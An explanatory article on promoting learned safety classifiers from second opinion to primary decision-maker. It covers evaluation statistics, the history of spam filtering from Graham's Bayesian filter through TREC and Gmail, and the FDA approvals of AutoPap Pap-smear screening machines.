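# When a learned classifier should take over a safety decision, and when to take it back

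## What it means for a model to decide first

A safety classifier is a computer model that has learned from examples to sort cases into classes such as safe and dangerous. Mail providers use classifiers to stop malicious messages, and medical laboratories use them to find abnormal cells. In most such places, a written rule or a person used to make the decision, and the classifier was added as a second opinion. Eventually someone has to decide whether to promote the model, which means letting its answer come first. A reversal condition is a circumstance, chosen by the organisation in advance, in which all or part of the decision goes back to the earlier rule or person.

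A company's mail server receives an email from an outside address with a spreadsheet attached, and must either deliver it or quarantine it. For years the company has relied on a written rule that quarantines any outside message with a program attached, and on a security analyst who reviews doubtful cases. The company now also has a model that scores how likely each message is to be malicious.

### Four positions

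The company can start with shadow use, in which the model scores every live message and the server records the score, but the rule still decides. The next step is to make the model a fallback. It judges only cases the rule does not cover, such as file types the rule does not mention, or rechecks messages the rule has passed.

When the model is primary and has a fallback, its answer takes effect on every message unless the analyst or the old rule decides instead. For instance, the analyst might handle messages with middling scores. When the model decides alone, no rule or person checks the message again.

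A weak model does limited damage as a fallback, because the rule settles most messages before they reach the model. Once the model is primary, each of its mistakes stands unless the fallback catches it, and the fallback can catch only mistakes in the messages that reach it. Diagnostic medicine has a close parallel. *Targeted test evaluation*, a framework for designing studies of medical tests, separates triage tests, which come before the existing test and determine who goes on to it, from add-on tests, which come after it, and replacement tests, which take its place. A patient whom the triage test clears never gets the second test, so the second test can't correct the first one's misses. Likewise, an analyst who reviews only the messages a mail model has held can't catch the harmful ones it let through.

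Shadow use tests the model on the real stream of cases without affecting anyone. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls this stage critical because live data contain the true mix of cases, which older training data may lack. A review of such "silent trials" in health care found no clear guidelines and large differences in how researchers run them, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Shadow use also cannot show how people will behave once they see the model's answers, because nobody sees them during this stage.

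### Replacing a rule and replacing a person

An administrator can read a rule and work out beforehand which messages it will hold and which it will miss. An attacker can do the same, and will send a different kind of file. A model may cover many cases for which nobody wrote a rule, but nobody can work out what it will do by reading it. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the internals of large models as so hard to understand that engineers cannot inspect them for gaps. A model may also give different answers to nearly identical cases. In one well-known demonstration, a change too small for the eye to notice made an image classifier classify a school bus as an ostrich.

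When a model takes over a decision from an analyst rather than a rule, its comparator (the rule or person it has to measure up to) is the analyst as they work in practice, backlog included. Analysts tire, and two of them may disagree about the same message, but they can also notice something odd that no rule lists and call the sender. The company can compare a model with a rule exactly by rerunning both on last month's mail, but to compare it with analysts, it also has to measure how they perform.

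People who work with a machine may also accept its answers without checking them, a tendency called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Expertise only partly protects against this. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a mammogram-reading experiment in which wrong AI suggestions cut very experienced readers' correct ratings from 82.3% to 45.5%. But people do not always defer to the AI. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they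 corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they had been right and the AI wrong, they kept their answer 64.6% of the time, but they did so in only 8 of 23 cases where they judged that a cited source supported the AI.

A human fallback catches fewer of the model's misses when the analyst accepts some of its answers without checking them. Suppose the model misses 10% of malicious messages and an analyst working alone would also miss 10%. If the analyst checks every message and the two err independently, only 1% get past both. If the analyst instead accepts half of the model's answers without reading the messages, 5.5% get through.

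### What a miss costs

A sensitivity figure is hard to judge on its own. *Systematic reviews and meta-analyses addressing comparative test accuracy questions* gives the example of a test that detects 70% of patients with a disease. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens to the other 30% and whether an existing test already finds 70%.

Suppose the company runs its rule and its model on the same 100,000 messages, of which 500 are malicious. A malicious message that gets through is a miss, or false negative. A harmless message that ends up in quarantine is a false alarm, or false positive. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that a rule or model catches, and specificity is the share of safe cases that it lets through.

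| | Rule | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Caught, of 500 malicious messages | 300 | 450 |
| Misses | 200 | 50 |
| False alarms, of 99,500 harmless messages | 1,990 | 2,985 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 90% |
| Specificity | 98% | 97% |

Plain accuracy is a poor guide here because a server that delivered every message would get 99.5% of them right. That is higher than the rule's 97.8%, which is in turn higher than the model's 97.0%.

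The useful comparison weighs the harm done by each kind of error. Switching to the model removes 150 misses and adds 995 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if one miss does more harm than about 6.6 false alarms (995/150). If a miss can let ransomware into the network and a false alarm delays an invoice by an hour, the switch is easy to justify. The old rule made the same tradeoff. Compared with no filter at all, it caught 300 more attacks and added 1,990 false alarms, again about 6.6 per catch, so anyone who thought the rule worth running should, on these numbers, accept the model.

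The break-even point depends on the share of dangerous cases. If only 50 messages in 100,000 were malicious, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the model would catch 15 more malicious messages than the rule and raise about 1,000 more false alarms. A miss would then have to be about 67 times as bad as a false alarm for the model and the rule to break even.

The model's 450 catches and 2,985 false alarms depend on the decision threshold, which the company chooses. The server holds any message that the model scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more malicious mail but also stops more harmless mail. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) chose the threshold for a model that reads infants' kidney scans by aiming for 90% sensitivity, because they judged misses particularly harmful. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes how developers at Duke's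 health system work out a cost per false positive and per false negative before a model enters silent use. They also count alerts per shift, which is sensible because a false alarm does more harm when the staff already have too many alerts to read.

### How much worse is acceptable

A company may want to use a model even if it catches no more than the analyst does, because the model answers at once and frees the analyst for other work. The company then has to specify how much worse than the analyst the model may be. Drug regulators have a method for this, which researchers have also used in trials of classifiers. Before the trial, the organisers must set a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest shortfall they will accept against the comparator, in this case the analyst.

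The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the US drug regulator's guidance, sets out the test. The starting assumption is that the new method is worse than the comparator by at least a set margin. To overturn that assumption, the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference must lie below the margin. Suppose the analyst catches 90% of malicious messages and the margin is 5 percentage points. If the interval for the model's shortfall runs from −1 to 3 points, the model passes. If it runs from −4 to 6, the model fails. The best estimate is still a shortfall of 1 point, but the trial was too small to rule out a shortfall of 5 points or more. For a model that truly equals the analyst, halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of malicious messages the trial needs.

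A model can also pass even though the trial shows it to be worse. This happens if, for example, the interval for how much worse it does runs from 1 to 4 points, which is above zero but below the margin. That may be acceptable if the model brings some other benefit. Chanda and colleagues, for example, allowed their citing system to fall at most 1 point below the same language models without citations, because they wanted traceable sources.

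Non-inferiority trials have a weakness that ordinary trials lack, because careless work tends to blur the difference between two methods, and here a blurred difference looks like success. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns of this. Mislabelled messages would have that effect, and so would a test set too easy to separate good methods from bad ones. A trial also proves very little if it shows only that a model is "not inferior" to an analyst who catches almost nothing. And if each new version of the model need only come within 5 points of the last, the losses can add up to nearly 15 points after three updates, even though every trial succeeds.

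### What a clean record proves

Sometimes the evidence for promoting a classifier is that nothing has gone wrong so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) encountered this argument from surgeons who reported series of keyhole operations with no deaths. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, they recommended the rule of three, a shortcut the statistician Hanley had published in 1983.

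Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. It succeeds once with probability 1 − p, and n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which so long a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 0.1% after 3,000 trials. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of operations, none of which had recorded a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100.

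For a classifier, the hard part is counting n. If the claim is about misses, only dangerous cases count as trials, and someone has to identify them. Among 3,000 messages the company would expect about 15 malicious ones, and catching all 15 would still be consistent with a miss rate as high as about 18% (from the exact formula, since n is small).

The trials must also be independent. Five hundred copies of one phishing email are closer to one trial than to 500. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that assuming independence can make reliability claims dangerously optimistic, although in some of its scenarios the assumption does little harm. The bound is also a worst case, not an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions. A company that put 3/n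 into its cost comparison as the model's real miss rate might reject a good model just because the test was short.

Finally, the derivation assumes that p is fixed. If the company retrains the model, or the mail changes, the old trials measured a different p, and strictly speaking the count must restart from zero. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) looks for a middle ground between discarding the old record and trusting it fully. In its example, a driverless car has driven through winter without failure and will now drive in summer, and an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous for it. On the most pessimistic reading of that belief, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count for as much as about 120 summer ones. More winter driving adds less and less, because it can't show how the seasons compare. The example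 assumes the car's software stays the same, and the paper leaves updates to future work.

### When live cases stop resembling the test

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the cases used to train and test a model and the cases it is later used on. It can arise because the training data never covered some conditions, because they came from a simulation, or because cases that used to be rare have become common. The cause can be mundane, as it was with the kidney-scan model of Kwong and colleagues. On scans held back from its original data, the model caught 92% of the obstructed kidneys and correctly classed 69% of the others as unobstructed. It was then run on new patients at the same Toronto hospital in a silent trial, where no doctor saw its answers and its errors harmed nobody. It classed all 523 kidneys as obstructed, which gave it a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. The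 new patients were younger, and the team first tried adjusting for age and for which kidney was affected, but that hardly helped. The main cause was the image format, because the original scans were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG. Once the team saved the new scans as JPEGs, most of the lost performance came back.

### Why safety engineers hesitate

Engineers who certify aircraft controls and railway signals check each component against a written specification of what it must do. The National Academies observe that the specification for a learned component is its set of training examples, which is always incomplete. Nobody knows how to write down, pixel by pixel, what counts as a car. Mathematical proofs of good behaviour cover only narrow kinds of disturbance and do not scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing.

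Safety standards allow for critical subsystems that fail less than once in a billion, whereas a National Academies committee notes that a 5% error rate counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. The committee calls this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone", and reports that some safety standards forbid certain uses of machine learning outright. By the rule of three, a company would need about three billion independent trials without a failure to support a one-in-a-billion claim from testing alone. Few mail servers need that level of safety, but another of the committee's objections applies to them too. Training usually minimises average error, which favours common cases over rare ones, and the dangerous cases are often rare.

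The textbook chapter *Safety* draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same facts. It advises engineers to treat every model as an unreliable component and to build safety into other parts of the system, much as a relief valve can protect a gas tank better than thicker walls. On the mail server, the old rule could always hold a few file types, whatever the model's score. The advice also means quarantining suspicious messages instead of deleting them, because the analyst can release a quarantined message but cannot undo an infection.

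Another safeguard is to let the model decide only within its operating domain, the cases and conditions for which it has evidence, and to hand everything else to the fallback. This requires a way to detect cases outside the domain. The National Academies point out that the detector is often a learned model too, and it makes its own errors. Its builders must assume that the unfamiliar cases they tested it on resemble those that will arise in use, and they cannot check this beforehand.

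## Spam filters: from written rules to learned scores

Email was one of the first fields in which a learned classifier took over a decision from written rules. Early spam filters were lists of features that programmers had noticed in unwanted mail, such as the greeting "Dear Friend" or a subject line in capitals. The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing such rules, and his *A Plan for Spam* (2002) explains why he gave them up. At first, a rule as simple as searching for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam he had collected and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of his good mail. But the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more good mail.

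Graham then used a program to determine from examples which words mattered. He told Haskins in an interview that he had invented only a variant of this approach, one that worked well and was easy to implement.

### Graham's filter, step by step

The program starts with two collections of Graham's own mail, about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 good ones. It splits each message, including the headers and hidden formatting code, into tokens. Most tokens are words, but some are strings such as "ff0000", the code for bright red, which turned out to be as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. It then counts how often each token occurs in each collection.

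Suppose a token occurs b times in the spam and g times in the good mail, and the collections contain B and G messages. The program estimates the probability that a message with this token is spam as:

p = (b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G)

The 2 protects good mail by counting every occurrence in a good message twice. Graham found by trial and error that this reduced false alarms. He also kept every p between 0.01 and 0.99, so that no single word could decide the result, and gave 0.4 to words that had appeared too rarely for a reliable estimate.

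When a new message arrives, the program picks the fifteen tokens whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5, in either direction, and combines them:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) / [(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₅)]

If P is above 0.9, the message is spam.

The example below ignores headers and uses a message that consists only of the words "urgent password invoice". The counts are invented, and each collection has 4,000 messages.

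| Token | Occurrences in spam | Occurrences in good mail | p without doubling | p with doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| urgent | 120 | 10 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| password | 60 | 10 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| invoice | 40 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Whole message | | | 0.98 | 0.86 |

Without doubling, the three words give odds of 12, 6 and 2/3 to 1 that the message is spam. Their product is 48 to 1, a probability of 0.98, so the message goes to the spam folder. Doubling halves each of the three odds, which lowers the product to 6 to 1, a probability of 0.86, so the message reaches the inbox.

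The formula assumes that spam and good mail are equally common and that each word is independent evidence. But a message that mentions a password is also likely to mention an account, and counting such words as independent pushes P towards 0 or 1. Graham noticed that few messages fell in the middle of the range, so it hardly mattered where he put the threshold.

Graham reported that the filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no good mail, but he tested it only on his own mail. Even if the zero covers all 4,000 good messages in his collection, the rule of three allows a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.075%, and the filter had learned from those same messages. A few months of ordinary use gave similar results. Graham (2002) reported in *Will Filters Kill Spam?* that he received about 45 spams a day and that roughly one a week reached his inbox, a miss rate of about 3 in 1,000.

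### SpamAssassin gives the model a vote

Graham's filter classified messages by their learned score alone. SpamAssassin, a popular open-source filter, combines a learned score with many hand-written tests. Each test that matches a message adds or subtracts points, and the filter marks the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold, usually 5 points. The learned component is one more test, with its probability converted into points.

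Suppose a filter marks a message as spam at 5 points, and its learned component can add at most 3.5. The other 1.5 points must then come from written tests, such as one for a forged date. The component can also subtract points, which can keep a good message that breaks several rules from being marked as spam. A model used this way has more influence than a fallback because it affects every message, but a bad model does less damage than it would as the primary classifier.

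Graham objected to the points system. He argued that nobody could say how many points a message should get for containing the word "sex", whereas he could calculate from his own mail that such a message had a 97% probability of being spam. This is a fair criticism of how programmers chose the weights, but it matters less for deciding whether to trust a filter, because anyone can count how much good mail a points system loses and how much spam it lets in. By 2005 there was a public test that measured both.

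### The TREC tests

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), organised by the US standards institute NIST, ran a spam track from 2005 to 2007. Participants' filters processed a sequence of messages and, according to NIST's *Overview*, were measured against a human assessor's judgements. *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2006) reports that in the first year the organisers tested 53 filters from 17 organisations on 318,482 messages.

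The test imitated a person using a filter. The software presented the messages one at a time, in the order they had arrived. The filter had to label each one as spam or good mail and give it a score. The software then revealed the right answer, which the filter could learn from before the next message.

Realistic mail was hard to find because few people will publish their email. The organisers used three private collections, which stayed with their owners, and built a public one. For the public collection, they combined 39,399 legitimate emails from the energy company Enron, released during a federal investigation, with 52,790 newer spam messages. They changed names, addresses and dates in the spam so that it looked as if Enron's staff had received it.

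Cormack and Lynam, in *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*, reported the two kinds of error separately and refused to report accuracy, because tuning a filter for accuracy leads to thresholds at odds with its purpose. They considered losing good mail much worse than admitting spam, but did not put a number on it. These are four of the results on the public collection:

| Filter | Good mail lost | Spam admitted | Spam admitted when the threshold is set to lose 0.1% of good mail |
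|---|---|---|---|
| Bogofilter | 0.01% | 10.47% | 3.4% |
| Compression model (Bratko) | 0.23% | 0.95% | 1.8% |
| SpamAssassin, learned component only | 0.25% | 1.29% | 2.6% |
| CRM114 | 2.56% | 0.15% | 2.6% |

At their own settings, Bogofilter lost about 4 good messages and CRM114 about 1,000, but CRM114 let in about 5,400 fewer spams. Graham thought that for most users losing a good message was about ten times as bad as receiving a spam, and by that weighting Bogofilter is the better choice. But this result depends on the filters' thresholds. When both are set to lose the same share of good mail, CRM114 lets in less spam (last column).

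The compression model, which works on characters instead of words, was the surprise of the year. It learns which characters tend to follow which others, and a new message is probably spam if a model trained on spam compresses it more than one trained on good mail does.

The SpamAssassin result is the most interesting one for deciding when a learned classifier should take over. The organisers ran the package in three versions: with its default settings, in one user's configuration, and with the learned component alone. Cormack's table lists only the best version from each source, which for SpamAssassin was the learned component alone, so the component did better by itself than when combined with the written rules. But the conditions favoured the learned component. It was given the correct answer after every message, which no real user supplies, and the filters had no network access, so a rule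 that looks up the sender on a blacklist could not work.

The organisers also found that users' labels were unreliable. One of the private collections belonged to a man they call Mr. X, who had used SpamAssassin for about eight months and reported the mistakes he noticed. To check the labels, the organisers ran several filters over his mail, and a person rechecked each message where a filter disagreed with the label. They found that 421 of the roughly 9,450 messages labelled as good were spam. A perfect filter scored against the uncorrected labels would have seemed to lose about 4.5% of his good mail.

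*The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2007) explains that the 2006 track used new collections but kept immediate feedback as its baseline. The organisers also planned tests with unreliable feedback. Cormack thought the main result of the first year was the evaluation method. Popular open-source filters had done well that year, though neither as well nor as badly as earlier reports had suggested, and he suspected that reports about other filters were equally unreliable.

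### Learned filters at Gmail and Microsoft

By the 2010s, large mail providers relied on learned filters at a scale no laboratory test could match. Bursztein, who worked on Gmail's defences against abuse, gave its error rates in *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks* (2018). Google had tuned its classifier to send only 0.05% of good mail to the spam folder and accepted that 0.1% of spam would reach the inbox. Someone who receives 20 good messages a day would lose one to the spam folder about every hundred days. Bursztein did not explain how Google had measured either rate, so these figures are weaker evidence than TREC's, although they describe a filter in real use.

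He also advised companies to plan for the classifier's mistakes by having people review doubtful high-stakes cases, allowing appeals and showing warnings inside the product. Gmail, for example, puts a banner on each message in the spam folder to explain why it is there. Google later added RETVec, which turns text into numbers and is designed to cope with the misspellings and look-alike characters that spammers use to disguise words.

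Learned filters still make mistakes that users notice. In April 2025 the model in Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service for organisations, began flagging genuine messages from the software company Adobe because they resembled spam. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* dates the problem to 22–24 April. On 25 April the service started marking mail from Gmail accounts as spam. BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) reports that Microsoft had restored the previous version of the model by 1 May, which fixed the Gmail problem. Until then, administrators could write their own rules to let Gmail messages through.

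When the model failed, Microsoft went back to an earlier model rather than to the written rules that models had replaced. Written rules could also have failed. In February 2026 an updated rule about web addresses, meant to catch more sophisticated phishing, sent legitimate Exchange Online mail to quarantine. According to Microsoft's incident notice, *EX1227432* (2026), the problem took a week to resolve, longer than either of the model's failures. Microsoft then released the quarantined messages.

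A spam filter can also fail because it is overloaded. On 24 January 2026, a brief fault at Gmail set off so many automatic retries that they overloaded the spam checks for nearly five hours. Automated monitoring alerted engineers ten minutes after the trouble began. According to Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026), Gmail still delivered the mail it could not check, sometimes a few minutes late, with a banner telling users that it had not scanned the message for spam or harmful software. The fallback was the users' own judgment, informed by that warning.

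### Rules return as a gate

While models took over the judgement of content, providers brought back written rules for a different question, namely whether a message really comes from the domain in its sender's address. Heaton (2026), in *Hotmail spent a weekend refusing mail from domains without DMARC*, explains the three public records involved:

- SPF lists the servers that may send mail for a domain.
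- DKIM attaches a digital signature to each message.
- DMARC checks that SPF or DKIM matches the visible "From" address, and tells the receiving server what to do if neither does.

Google has required all three since February 2024 from anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail. Microsoft followed on 5 May 2025 with the same threshold for Outlook.com, its free mail service. Microsoft's *Announcements* said that messages without the records would go to the junk folder at first and be rejected later. But BetaNews' *Microsoft cracks down on bulk email with strict new Outlook rules* (2025) reported that rejection began on the first day. KampaignLab's *Email Deliverability* (2026), a marketing guide, says the grace period for bulk senders ended in November 2025.

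A written rule suits this question because it has an exact answer. A server is either on the domain's list or not, and a spammer cannot change that by rewording the message. But the rule does not check the content. Spammers can register their own domain and set up all three records correctly, so a message that passes the rule still has to go to the model.

An organisation's own settings can also let harmful messages through. Organisations often tell their mail system to accept certain messages whatever the checks find, perhaps because a supplier has set up its records badly. Microsoft found that such exceptions applied to 63% of the emails impersonating business services in September 2026 (Touil 2026, *Microsoft*). The rule had identified these messages correctly, but the customers' exceptions overrode it.

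### Why so little evidence was enough

Nobody ran anything like a drug trial before letting learned filters sort mail. Graham tested on one mailbox, TREC used a few collections, and Gmail's published rates came from Google itself. Letting the filters decide was still reasonable for most mail, largely because spam in the inbox usually wastes only a second or two, and a good message in the spam folder is still there if the recipient looks for it.

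Users also keep testing the filter after its release. Graham proposed giving them two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam, so that each deletion would label an example. A provider with millions of users can learn within hours that a new version is doing badly and restore the old one, so it needs less evidence before release than a hospital would.

This argument depends on users finding the errors. Cormack and Lynam wrote that people search the spam folder "perhaps rarely or never". Graham saw that the problem gets worse as filters improve, because a user who finds only spam in the folder week after week will stop looking. The labels are then lopsided, because users report spam they see in the inbox but not an invoice they never notice in the spam folder. A filter that treats the lack of a complaint as confirmation will learn that such invoices are spam.

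When a server rejects a message outright, the recipient can't find it in a spam folder. This happened at Outlook.com from 6 to 9 November 2026, after Microsoft released a faulty update to its spam rules. Independent tests traced the rejections to missing DMARC records. During the fault, the testing firm DMARKOFF sent a message without such a record to 16 mailboxes. All 16 refused it, then accepted the same message once the firm had added the most basic record. The faulty rule was in effect running outside its operating domain, because Microsoft's published requirement covered only bulk senders and the rule also rejected one-line replies from small offices.

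Microsoft rolled back the update after about 65 hours. This stopped further rejections, but senders had to resend the mail that had already been rejected. Recipients could not have found these messages in any folder, according to Windows Central's *That missing Outlook email may never have arrived*, and some senders saw only an error notice full of acronyms. Earlier that year, according to Slashdot's *Emails To Outlook.com Rejected By Faulty Or Overzealous Blocking Rules*, the service refused invoices, notifications and authentication emails for much of a week, apparently because of faulty or overly strict blocking of network addresses. Microsoft acknowledged that it was rejecting mail from some addresses at higher rates.

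Bursztein defines Gmail's false-alarm rate of 0.05% as good mail that ends up in the spam folder, so it doesn't count mail that Gmail refuses to accept. A provider could lower a rate defined this way by rejecting more messages outright, even though its users would be worse off. To count these losses, it would have to look at bounce reports and complaints from senders, or accept a random sample of the messages it would normally refuse and check how many are good.

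The other difficulty is that spammers adapt. Graham compared most earlier anti-spam methods to pesticides that breed resistant insects. He expected learned filters to hold up better, because a spammer who disguises a word with a digit creates a new token that good mail never contains, which the filter soon learns to associate with spam. He also wanted each user to have a personal filter. One spam had got through his own because it happened to mention Perl and Python, programming languages that often came up in his good mail. A spammer could do this on purpose, but would need to know each recipient's vocabulary. A filter shared by millions lacks that protection, since spammers can open an account and send themselves test messages until one gets through.

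TREC could not measure how well a filter withstands spammers who study it and adapt, because its organisers fixed the order and content of the messages before they ran any filter. The spam changed over time but never in response to the filter under test, so a good score showed only that a filter could keep up with the spam of its day. Spammers' adaptation also limits how long a rollback remains safe. Last week's model was trained on nearly all the tricks now in use, but a model from two years ago would face spam written to get past its successors.

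## Pap smear readers: approved as a second check, then as the first reader

The AutoPap, a machine that read Pap smears, needed two approvals from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whereas mail providers gave their filters more authority without asking a regulator. The first approval, in 1995, let laboratories use the machine to recheck slides that a person had already read as normal. The second, in 1998, let it clear some slides without a person reading them.

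For a Pap smear, a doctor or nurse takes cells from the cervix, and a laboratory stains them on a glass slide and looks for cancer or for changes that can lead to it. A trained screener searches the whole slide, where a few abnormal cells may lie among thousands of normal ones, partly hidden by blood or mucus. The work is tiring, and *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), the report of an English trial of machines that read smears, cites guidelines that limited screeners to five hours at the microscope in any 24. American laboratories handled more than 50 million smears a year in the 1990s and found about 2 million abnormal. In *Points to Consider for Cervical Cytology Devices* (1994), the FDA warned manufacturers that at this volume even a small difference in performance could have major consequences.

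American screeners grade abnormal slides as ASCUS (cells of uncertain significance), LSIL (low-grade changes) or HSIL (high-grade changes). A biopsy gives a firmer diagnosis, graded from CIN1 to CIN3. English doctors treat CIN2 or worse, which researchers write as CIN2+.

### How the AutoPap ranked slides

The AutoPap digitized each slide, and its software picked out the cells, measured their features, and gave the whole slide one score for how likely it was to contain an abnormality. Lee, Wilhelm and colleagues (1997), in *AutoPap System Performance in Screening for Low Prevalence and Small Cell Abnormalities*, report that the scoring was trained on 4,174 slides from ten laboratories. Scores matched the severity of the diagnosis well, and the machine was about as sensitive to slides with few abnormal cells as to slides with many.

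PAPNET, a rival machine, used a neural network to choose the 128 most suspicious areas of a slide and displayed them on a screen. A person then decided whether the slide was normal. The AutoPap of the 1990s could separate slides that needed a human reader from those that did not, but it did not point to any cells.

### Why rechecking was not enough

American laboratories typically reread a random 10% of the slides that their screeners had passed as normal. On 29 September 1995 the FDA approved the AutoPap for rechecking such slides. The FDA's *Neopath, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the AutoPap 300 QC System* (1996) states that the machine was not to replace the separate rereading of "high risk" slides. PAPNET received a similar approval that November. Both machines served as a second check, so a person had already missed any abnormal slide that they overlooked.

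NeoPath, the AutoPap's maker, applied in June 1996 to use it for initial screening. That September the FDA's panel of outside advisers recommended against approval. The panel wanted more prospective studies comparing the AutoPap with ordinary reading by people, according to *In Brief*, a notice in the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet.

The rechecking evidence did not show how the machine would rank abnormal slides that screeners had already caught. Suppose a laboratory reads 10,000 slides, of which 400 are abnormal, and its screeners catch 320 and miss 80. A random 10% recheck would include about 8 of the missed slides. If the machine's choice of 10% includes 40, it is five times as good as chance, and a rechecking study would show this. But the study would include none of the 320 slides that the screeners caught. If the machine would have ranked 16 of those among the least suspicious quarter,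 letting it clear that quarter would lose 16 cases that screeners now find. The laboratory might still find more cases overall, since the machine's recheck gains 32 more than a random one, but only a study of the whole process could show this.

Under the FDA's 1994 guidance, a manufacturer could test a machine on stored smears, but the agency would treat the result only as a feasibility study. The FDA wanted the study population to resemble the patients the machine was meant for, with three to five sites in different regions and readers who did not know each other's results.

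### The study behind the 1998 approval

NeoPath amended its application in August 1997 with prospective data from about 31,500 slides. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reports that the main study covered more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories.

*The AutoPap system for primary screening in cervical cytology* (1998) describes two processes that every slide went through. In the first, a screener read the slide in the usual way, and the laboratory reread a random 10% as quality control. In the second, the AutoPap ranked all the slides, and the laboratory filed roughly the lowest quarter as normal without a human reading. Screeners read the rest knowing each slide's ranking, and the laboratory reread about the top 15%. When the two processes disagreed about a slide, further review determined the right answer.

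The AutoPap process found significantly more of the abnormal slides, both at ASCUS or worse and at LSIL or worse, which was a stronger claim than non-inferiority. It also appeared to raise fewer false alarms, and it was equivalent at recognising slides too poor to read. But most abnormal smears are mild. In the later English trial, about five in six fell into the two mildest grades, so we can learn relatively little about the dangerous ones from a result for all abnormal slides together.

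The same study also counted infections, which some laboratories report. *AutoPap System Detection of Infections and Benign Cellular Changes*, by Wilbur, Prey and colleagues, counted an infection as real if either process reported it. Of 2,925 infections on 25,124 slides, ordinary practice found 73% and the AutoPap process 68%. Wilbur, whose address on the paper is NeoPath's, and his colleagues called the two statistically equivalent. The gap is 5 percentage points as a share of infections but only 0.6 points as a share of all slides, so whether the two count as equivalent depends heavily on the margin chosen. Ordinary practice was also an unreliable comparator, since it missed more than a quarter of the infections.

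The advisers met again on 28 January 1998 to consider a machine that would select smears for "no further review", according to the FDA's *Hematology and Pathology Devices Panel of the Medical Devices Advisory Committee* (1998). The panel voted 8 to 0 to recommend approval with conditions, as The Gray Sheet's *Neopath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening* reported. The FDA approved the new use on 5 May.

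### What the label allowed

Under the approved wording in the FDA's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated* (1998), the machine could mark no more than 25% of the slides it had successfully processed as needing no further review, and it had to pick at least 15% for a second human reading. Laboratories could use it only on conventional smears that they had not designated "high risk".

Willis, Barton and colleagues (2005), in *Cervical screening programmes*, a review for Britain's National Health Service, found that the AutoPap failed to process about 7 to 8% of slides. In a laboratory with 100,000 eligible slides a year, people would have to read about 7,500 in the ordinary way. Of the other 92,500, the machine could clear at most about 23,000 alone, and it would send at least 14,000 for a second reading. It was the primary reader, with no fallback, only for the slides it cleared, and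 a person still made the diagnosis for all the others.

The label did not set a miss rate at which a laboratory had to go back to reading every slide. To know its own miss rate, a laboratory would have had to keep rereading a sample of the slides the machine had cleared.

PAPNET was never approved as a first reader, and studies of it in that role had mixed results. Willis and colleagues reviewed one from Costa Rica with 7,323 slides, 114 of them from women with high-grade changes or cancer. Conventional readers graded 67.5% of those 114 as high-grade or worse, while readers using PAPNET graded only 49.1% that way. The PAPNET readers marked 86.0% as abnormal in some way, compared with 79.8% for conventional readers, a difference that could be due to chance. The PAPNET readers seem to have noticed the abnormal cells but judged them less serious. The two groups also worked in different countries,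 so PAPNET may not have caused the difference in grading. A Dutch study with seven years of follow-up found no significant difference between PAPNET and conventional reading.

PAPNET's maker went out of business in 1999. The AutoPap remained in use, but by the end of 2001 only 45 American laboratories had any version of it. In Britain, one machine cost more than £500,000.

### The Manchester trial

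Reviewers outside the United States were not convinced by the evidence. In *Effectiveness and cost effectiveness of automated and semi-automated cervical screening devices*, a review for New Zealand, Broadstock concluded that nobody could reliably determine the new machines' sensitivity and specificity. Willis and colleagues thought the evidence was too weak to recommend the machines in Britain.

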